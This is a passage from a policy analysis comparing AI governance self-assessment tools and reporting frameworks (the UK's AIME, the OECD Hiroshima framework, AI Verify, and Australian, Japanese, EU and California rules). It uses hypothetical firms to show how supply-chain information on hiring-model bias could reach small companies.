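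Dogwood could tick a box in AIME to say that it looks for unfair outcomes. Under AI Verify, it would have to cite evidence, such as its latest quarterly comparison. Whoever wrote the answer would then see the 30% and 18% figures, which would make the gap harder to overlook, though Dogwood could still ignore it.

Unlike AIME, AI Verify also examines a particular system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* names the model and its use, and explains that companies can show their results to customers and others to build trust. Only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. This rule prevents firms from removing unfavourable pages, but not from entering false answers. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot with more than 30 organisations, in which specialist firms tested the applications of companies using generative AI. For a product like Dogwood's,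 such a test would be much more useful than another questionnaire.

Australia has already tried the kind of simplification DSIT plans. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced ten "guardrails" with six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing information, testing, and keeping humans in control. Its introductory version lists 30 actions and marks 13 of them to do first. A beginner can therefore start by making an AI register and leave independent testing for later, much as the UK respondents wanted.

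The guidance uses hiring as an example, warning that a biased shortlisting system could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone noticed. It also advises organisations buying AI to ask for proof that the supplier has tested it properly. If Dogwood's customers followed this advice, Dogwood would have to show its test results to someone outside the company, which AIME never required.

A separate screening tool has yes-or-no questions about each planned use of AI. If any answer is yes, the firm should consult its senior leaders or a governance committee before going further (National AI Centre, 2025). The tool is cruder than AIME's planned ratings, but its result leads directly to a decision about a particular product.

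Japan's guidelines come closest to the separate paths that UK respondents suggested. They have different parts for companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their business, according to an outline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The part for developers draws on the Hiroshima code of conduct. Dogwood would mainly read the part for providers. The latest version of the guidelines came out on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The ministry tells each business to make a checklist that suits its own circumstances. That avoids irrelevant questions, but a firm that doesn't understand its risks may leave the most important ones off its list.

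### How well organisations rate themselves

Self-assessment depends on people judging their own work accurately, and Australian data suggest that they often don't. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the National AI Centre, surveyed 418 people in charge of AI at their organisations. Of these, 58% were highly confident in their human control of AI, but only 23% had put specific oversight measures in place. The survey also found gaps of 27 to 33 percentage points in testing, accountability, and letting people challenge decisions.

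Both sets of figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the respondents' organisations, so the survey can't show how far their claims differ from what they do. The 23% could be too high, because some respondents may have counted measures that exist only on paper. Still, respondents gave much less flattering answers when a question was specific. This supports AIME's approach of asking whether a firm has a particular record or process, rather than whether it manages AI responsibly.

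Fifth Quadrant has since turned the survey into an online self-assessment tool, which gives an organisation a score out of 100 and a tailored report. Nearly 250 organisations have used it, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that they averaged 44. They were much more likely to have visible forms of governance than controls on systems in use:

| Practice | Organisations that had adopted it |
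|---|---|
| Engaging business leaders on responsible AI | 53% |
| An AI risk or governance committee | 45% |
| A way for members of the public to seek redress for harm | 21% |
| Robust processes to detect new problems after launch | 20% |
| Oversight designed for self-learning or autonomous systems | 17% |

Fairness was the weakest of the five areas the tool measures, averaging 7 out of 20. Only 32% of organisations had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias. Dogwood's low rating would be quite typical.

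Fifth Quadrant also asked these organisations to rate their own ability to use AI responsibly. They averaged 5.9 out of 10, equivalent to 59 out of 100, which is 15 points above their average measured score of 44. Fifth Quadrant considers the two scores close and takes this as a sign that the organisations weren't overstating their progress. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but the figures seem to show mild overconfidence.

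It also argues that 44 is a fair estimate for the whole country because the earlier survey produced an average of 43. But users of the online tool were more likely to be in the lowest category (31%, compared with 17% in the survey) and in the highest (21%, compared with 12%). The tool seems to attract both beginners looking for help and advanced organisations that expect to do well.

### Whether self-assessment changes anything

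No published study seems to test whether organisations manage AI better after completing a self-assessment. The UK respondents said that AIME's questions would help them find gaps, but they hadn't used the tool in its final form. Fifth Quadrant found that organisations with high scores reported more benefits from AI standards than those with low scores, but well-run companies might do better on both counts without the standards being the cause.

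The nearest evidence comes from cyber security. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026) reports research by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with 2,500 users of the Cyber Action Toolkit. The toolkit breaks the work into small steps, explains each one and lets a firm track its progress, which the research found encouraged action more effectively than static guidance. CyberSmart sells security services to small firms and wants a similar toolkit for AI, so it isn't a neutral source. The result is still plausible, and it suggests that DSIT may have dropped the more useful part of AIME, the interactive format and tailored actions that set it apart from ordinary guidance.

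A government could properly test a self-assessment tool without much difficulty. It could offer the tool to 200 small firms chosen at random from 400 volunteers, then visit all 400 a year later to see which had a complete record of their AI systems and had tested them for bias. Comparing the two groups would show what the tool had changed, and comparing the visitors' findings with the firms' answers would show how honestly the firms had filled it in.

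A cheaper option is to ask the same organisations again a year later. Among users of Fifth Quadrant's tool, 34% said they planned to start monitoring for model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time, and 25% planned to add oversight for autonomous systems. If most of them said they had done so, that would be some evidence that the exercise had led them to act, although their answers would still be self-reported.

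## How reporting frameworks and self-assessment tools are meant to fit together

When DSIT published the draft of AIME in November 2024, it called the tool complementary to the OECD's Hiroshima framework. DSIT said the framework would promote transparency "among companies developing the most advanced AI systems", while AIME would be "an accessible starting point for organisations of any size". This was still a plan, as the Hiroshima framework did not open until three months later and DSIT never finished AIME.

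"Complementary" could mean several things:

- The two instruments have different users, so neither duplicates the other.
- One organisation uses both in turn, starting with AIME and later publishing a Hiroshima report.
- Developers' public reports give their customers the information they need to assess themselves.

DSIT describes who each instrument is for, which best fits the idea that they serve different users. Small firms would benefit more if information passed down the supply chain, but DSIT's guidance doesn't explain how anything in a developer's report would reach a firm filling in AIME.

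### Whether they have different users

The two groups overlapped even in DSIT's description, because "any size" includes the largest developers. DSIT suggested that a big company could use AIME for one division or subsidiary at a time. Alder, the hypothetical frontier developer, could file a Hiroshima report on the whole company and use AIME to check its human resources department, which might sort CVs with another supplier's software.

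The Hiroshima process has always covered more than frontier developers. The title of its code of conduct refers to organisations "developing" advanced AI, but Bogen and colleagues point out that the G7's founding documents also include deployers, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. Since the 2026 redesign, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* has explicitly invited developers, deployers and providers across the value chain to take part. The OECD designed version 2.0 with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind.

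The reporting form doesn't suit every organization invited to complete it. In the first round, the Canadian company TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, used its report to describe how it advises clients. Some small developers cited many standards, which made them look more mature than most firms of their size.

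Hiroshima reports and AIME share many potential users, but one firm could still have a good use for both because they serve different purposes. A small firm publishes a Hiroshima report partly to impress customers, so it has a reason to write about its best practices, while it would fill in AIME to find its weakest practices.

### Whether one prepares a firm for the other

The table compares the draft of AIME, version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form and the framework that California requires from large frontier developers.

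| Topic | AIME | Hiroshima version 2.0 | California's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| System records | Whether the firm has a record of all its AI systems, and how often it reviews the record | No question about an inventory | No inventory; covers only the developer's frontier models |
| Risk assessment | Whether the firm assesses its systems and has defined when it would stop developing or using one | How the organisation finds risks, decides which are "unreasonable" and approves deployment | Thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, with tests and safeguards |
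| Data | Where training data came from, and whether they are good enough and representative | Measures for data quality and fairness, and how developers share information about sources | Not among the ten topics |
| Incidents | Whether people can report problems, who deals with them and whether the firm documents the outcome | Similar questions, plus whether the organisation exchanges reports with outsiders | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
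| Communication | Which documents users and others need, and whether the firm provides them | What the organisation publishes, how often it updates this and how it shares test results | The developer must publish the framework, and a transparency report with each new model |

Incident handling carries over best. AIME has a question on whether the firm documents every reported concern and the result of any investigation, and question 23 of the OECD's form is almost the same. But AIME needs only a "yes", whereas the Hiroshima form also requires a description. Suppose Dogwood, the hypothetical 30-person firm whose hiring software runs on Alder's model, keeps a log of complaints. Its Hiroshima answer might read:

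> Employers and applicants can report problems by email. An engineer investigates within three days and records the cause and the fix. Our chief technology officer reviews open cases every month.

Dogwood couldn't copy this from its AIME questionnaire, but it could write it in five minutes because the questionnaire had already prompted it to set up the log.

The best argument for completing AIME before the Hiroshima report is that AIME's first section, the record of AI systems, makes a firm much less likely to overlook one. No Hiroshima question would reveal that Dogwood had forgotten its transcription service, so its report could describe excellent oversight of the hiring software and omit a tool that records confidential meetings.

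Thresholds set for a self-assessment carry over only partly to a transparency report. One question in DSIT's draft is whether a firm has defined the "risk thresholds or critical conditions" that would make it stop developing or using a system. Dogwood could decide to switch off its ranking feature if the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists exceeded ten percentage points. It could reuse this rule in its Hiroshima report, since the OECD accepts thresholds based on the severity of harm as well as on a model's abilities.

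The rule would not help with the framework California requires, which must set thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Testing for these abilities takes specialists and a version of the model without safeguards. The framework must also cover the risk of a model getting around human oversight while its developer uses it in-house, and AIME has no question about this.

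A frontier AI framework is also not a more advanced version of AIME. Alder could comply with California's law without listing the AI tools its staff use or checking whether its recruitment software is fair. The law applies to a company once it trains a large enough model, however poor its governance or records.

Even the step from AIME to Hiroshima is optional. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations with less mature processes can use the Hiroshima form itself to improve their risk management, while more experienced ones use it to reflect and coordinate. A small firm could therefore start there, although the form gives it no rating or advice. DSIT instead expected AIME to help firms reach a basic level of compliance with the standards it draws on, such as ISO/IEC 42001. That may suit Dogwood better than a public report, because an outside body can certify a firm against the ISO standard.

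### What small firms cannot see

Neither instrument helps much if a firm lacks the information to answer its questions. Respondents to the UK consultation told DSIT that firms using AI as a service or building on pre-trained models often can't see their suppliers' processes or training data, so they struggle with questions about bias, due diligence and where data came from. Respondents wanted an alternative path through AIME for these firms.

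Bogen and colleagues found the same problem with the Hiroshima form. Small firms in narrow markets often knew little about the companies upstream, and their clients or partners held the information the firms needed to answer questions about data quality and risk. The study also warns that deployers may struggle to adopt AI if developers give them only public model cards and system cards.

Neither source gives the number of firms affected, but the finding is convincing because it came up with two different questionnaires, one private and one public. The UK consultation closed in January 2025, before the OECD had published any Hiroshima reports, so its respondents couldn't have looked up their suppliers' answers. Small firms still had the problem a year later, when Bogen and colleagues wrote their paper and 24 reports were online.

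### Which documents would answer Dogwood's questions

Dogwood got stuck on AIME's questions about its suppliers. The table shows what Dogwood could learn from documents about Alder's model. The third column lists only what the law requires, though a system card often contains more.

| What Dogwood needs to know | Alder's Hiroshima report | Alder's transparency report or system card | EU documentation for downstream companies |
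|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents it can add to its record | Links to what Alder publishes | The report itself | A description of the model and how to integrate it |
| What data Alder used | How Alder shares information about its sources, perhaps with links | Nothing required | Broad categories, such as web crawling or user data |
| How Alder prepared the data | Its measures for data quality and fairness | Nothing required | A general description, ideally about 300 words |
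| Whether Alder checked for bias | Whether it publishes results for different groups, perhaps with links | Nothing required | Nothing; only authorities can get this item |
| Whether the model is suitable for hiring | Whether it publishes appropriate and inappropriate uses, perhaps with links | Intended uses and general restrictions | Intended or restricted uses, and suitable or unsuitable types of product |

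No document would let Dogwood answer "yes" when AIME asks whether it has records of the "full extent" of the training data. Such records would be of limited use anyway, because 30 people couldn't search trillions of words for prejudice. Results from Alder's bias tests would be far more useful. A note in AIME suggests asking for them, but Dogwood never reached it.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* comes close to something similar. It has an entry, with a recommended length of 200 words, for any methods the developer used to address identifiable biases in its training data. The AI Office and national authorities can request this entry, but the form doesn't mark it as information for companies that build on the model.

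The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, and one of the main reasons a national authority may request entries from the form is to check high-risk products built on another company's model. Once the high-risk rules apply, an official examining Dogwood's software could read what Alder did about bias, but Dogwood could not, even though it is responsible for the software. Downstream companies already receive a longer description of how Alder cleaned and processed the data, so any objection from Alder that sharing the entry with Dogwood would reveal commercial secrets seems weak.

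Dogwood could still ask, because the European Commission's text of the code lets downstream companies request relevant parts of the documentation "or other necessary information". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer must provide the necessary documents and clarifications within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. Dogwood could reasonably argue that a company selling hiring software needs to know about bias. Alder could reply that the form deliberately omits this entry for downstream companies. The code encourages developers to publish their documentation, which would settle the matter, but doesn't require it.

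appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* makes a broader complaint that downstream companies can't see a model's architecture, data management or energy use. The form now gives them a general description of the architecture and some information about data, so the complaint holds mainly for energy use and the more detailed entries on data.

The EU documentation also goes only one step down the supply chain. Dogwood receives it for Alder's model because Dogwood builds a product on that model, but not for the coding assistant its staff use. An employer that buys Dogwood's software gets nothing directly from Alder and has to rely on what Dogwood passes on. AIME covers this with questions about whether a firm gives users suitable documents and tells customers about possible impacts.

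A Hiroshima report is most useful to Dogwood as a guide to other documents. One box in question 15 is for organisations that publish summaries of test results, including "differential outcomes across user groups", and respondents are asked for links. Dogwood can find the results in minutes if Alder ticks the box and gives a link, and knows it will have to ask if Alder leaves the box empty. The benefit is modest, but this is the clearest example of a public report helping with a private self-assessment.

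### What Dogwood could do with the answer

Dogwood's software shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women with similar qualifications. Suppose Alder had tested its model on 10,000 pairs of CVs that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. If the model picked the man's CV 50% of the time, names alone probably wouldn't explain the gap, and Dogwood should first look at the 200 old applications in its standing instructions to the model. If the model picked the man's CV 60% of the time, Dogwood should try removing names before applications go to the model.

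Only Dogwood's own comparison could reveal the gap, though Alder's result would help Dogwood find the cause. A result from Alder that showed no gap wouldn't prove that the hiring software was fair, because Dogwood's instructions change how the model behaves. The supply-chain idea is sound in principle because each company has information the other lacks, but the rules don't reliably get the most useful information to the firm that needs it.

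The Hiroshima form could do more to make this connection. It lets model developers tick a box if they give downstream companies "information or tools" on data quality, but it doesn't require them to list what they offer. It also has no equivalent of AIME's questions about whether a firm requests documents from its suppliers. Adding a question for each side would help:

Developers can be asked which test results they give to customers on request, and under what conditions. Their customers can be asked which test results they have requested from suppliers and which they received.

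If 50 customers reported asking Alder for bias tests and none had received them, anyone comparing the reports could see the problem.

### One form or several

UK respondents suggested giving AIME different paths for companies of different sizes and roles. This would have kept AIME as one form, and its planned decision tree could have shown each firm only the questions that applied to it. A single form also suits companies with more than one role, such as Dogwood, which develops an application and uses other companies' tools. With separate forms, Dogwood would have to choose one or fill in two. Customers could also compare Alder's and Dogwood's answers more easily if both answered the same questions in the same terms.

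Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form shows how hard it is to tailor questions to an organisation's role and size. Its role labels let an application developer skip only one question, and its optional question about the organisation's size doesn't change the questions that follow.

One argument for separate instruments is that people want conflicting things from a shared one. Small firms want fewer and simpler questions, while people worried about frontier models want harder ones. Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate "HAIP-lite" so that the OECD can include organisations with limited capacity without lowering its expectations for everyone else. DSIT reached a similar view after the consultation.

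Publicity is a stronger reason than firm size to keep reporting frameworks and self-assessment tools separate. Dogwood might admit in private that it has no definition of fairness, but it would hesitate to tell every potential customer. A form that is always public will discourage some firms from admitting weaknesses, even if its questions suit them well.

Reporting frameworks and self-assessment tools can share the same questions even if their results are kept separate. An organisation can already use the Hiroshima form as a basic self-assessment tool by completing the Word copy and never submitting it. The best arrangement would probably be a shared set of questions, with paths by size and role, that a firm could first answer privately in return for advice. It could publish its answers later, once it had dealt with the worst problems. The questions would have to be kept up to date, and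 the OECD is the obvious candidate to do this because it already runs the public form.

Frontier developers' legal disclosures should stay separate from general questionnaires. They concern catastrophic risks that Dogwood can't assess, and a false statement in them can lead to a fine. Including them would also make a questionnaire longer for thousands of firms when they apply to only a handful.

### Procurement as a link

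Customers can connect reporting frameworks and self-assessment tools through their purchasing requirements. DSIT considered requiring the government's AI suppliers to use AIME. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies could count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts, choosing partners or giving out funding.

Suppose a city council wants to buy hiring software. It asks each bidder to show how its product treats men and women, and to supply the model developer's own bias tests. Dogwood and three competitors build on Alder's model, so all four forward the second request to Alder. Alder might ignore one 30-person customer, but it has more reason to answer four that could lose a contract. The council's request would therefore be much more effective than a question in AIME at getting information from Alder.

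As UK respondents pointed out, the main danger is that small firms might leave government contracts to larger competitors. Respondents suggested lighter requirements for small firms and a phased start for any new rule. A phased start would particularly help firms like Dogwood, which need time to get information from their suppliers.

Another problem with requiring a Hiroshima report is that companies in some countries can't file one. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments supported the Hiroshima process but whose organisations couldn't file reports, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. The position of three of the 13, all EU members, was unclear. A council that required bidders to have a report would exclude suppliers from some of these countries, however safe their products were.

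Buyers also shouldn't give credit just because a report exists. The OECD warns that recognizing participants does not mean it endorses their practices or AI systems, and a company could earn that recognition with a report full of weak answers. Buyers do better to ask for specific evidence, partly because they can check it. The council could run 500 sample applications through Dogwood's software on its own, but it would need an audit to check 54 answers about Dogwood's internal processes.

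### The OECD's due diligence guidance as a bridge

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is the most developed attempt to link customers and suppliers. Due diligence here means identifying and dealing with harm that a company or its business partners might cause. The OECD released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*) in February 2026 (G&Institute, *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*), the same month DSIT announced that it was dropping AIME.

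The guidance is voluntary and covers the whole supply chain, from companies that provide data, computing power or money to those that only use AI. It has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Tell others what the company has done.
6. Help to put harm right where appropriate.

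The second step includes a list of what users of AI should find out from developers they have flagged as high-risk. It covers the standards a developer has committed to, the main risks it has found, how it decided which to address first, what it has done about them and how it measures the results. The OECD names the Hiroshima code as one of the commitments to look for. A user could find much of this information in a Hiroshima report and ask the developer only about the rest. If the developer won't answer, the guidance suggests using academic studies, safety ratings or reports from campaign groups while continuing to ask.

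CV-sorting software is among the guidance's examples of high-risk uses, so employers should put these questions to Dogwood. Dogwood could adapt them for Alder:

> Our product uses your model to rank job applicants. Please send us any tests of whether it treats similar applicants differently by sex, age or ethnicity, and tell us what you changed as a result. We are willing to sign a confidentiality agreement.

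The guidance recommends putting such expectations into contracts and, as a last resort, leaving a supplier that won't cooperate. It acknowledges that leaving may be impossible when only a few companies develop general-purpose models. It suggests that small firms pool resources. If 40 hiring-software companies sent Alder the same request, they could share the cost of studying the reply, as long as they stayed within competition law.

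A related idea is to concentrate on "control points", which are companies that deal with many others and that regulators already oversee or soon will. The OECD says foundation model developers may qualify. If a customer confirms that Alder does its own due diligence, the customer has less need to investigate every company behind Alder, such as the firms that label its data. This would save a lot of work, but customers would have to check that Alder's due diligence covers the right risks. An employer, for example, would learn about biological weapons risks from Alder's compliance with California's law, but almost nothing about discrimination.

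The guidance also addresses the confusion that led DSIT to create AIME. For each step, its tables list related provisions in the Hiroshima code, the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify and the Australian and Japanese guidelines. For the UK, they list DSIT's introduction to AI assurance rather than AIME. The OECD stresses that related provisions are not equivalent, so a firm can use the tables to find overlaps but not to prove compliance.

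The guidance is weak as a bridge for small firms because it is mainly for multinational companies and contains far more suggestions than Dogwood could work through, although the OECD says effort should be proportionate to a firm's size. AusNCP reported that the OECD was developing an online tool, due in mid-2026, to help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks. If done well, the tool would suit Dogwood better than the full guidance.

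In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, campaigners at OECD Watch are disappointed that the OECD's guidance doesn't identify AI's many human and environmental risks, though they still consider it useful. The OECD says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks to keep it current. That is workable for a large company with a compliance department, but a small firm may not know which risks to look for.

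Unlike AIME and the Hiroshima framework, the guidance offers a way to complain. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines on business conduct have national contact points, and any person or organisation can bring a case to one if they think a company has broken the guidelines. A rejected job applicant could do this, and so could Dogwood if Alder kept refusing to discuss bias. The contact point can arrange mediation and must issue a final statement, which may include recommendations. Alder wouldn't have to follow them, but an official statement would be harder to ignore than a letter from a 30-person customer.
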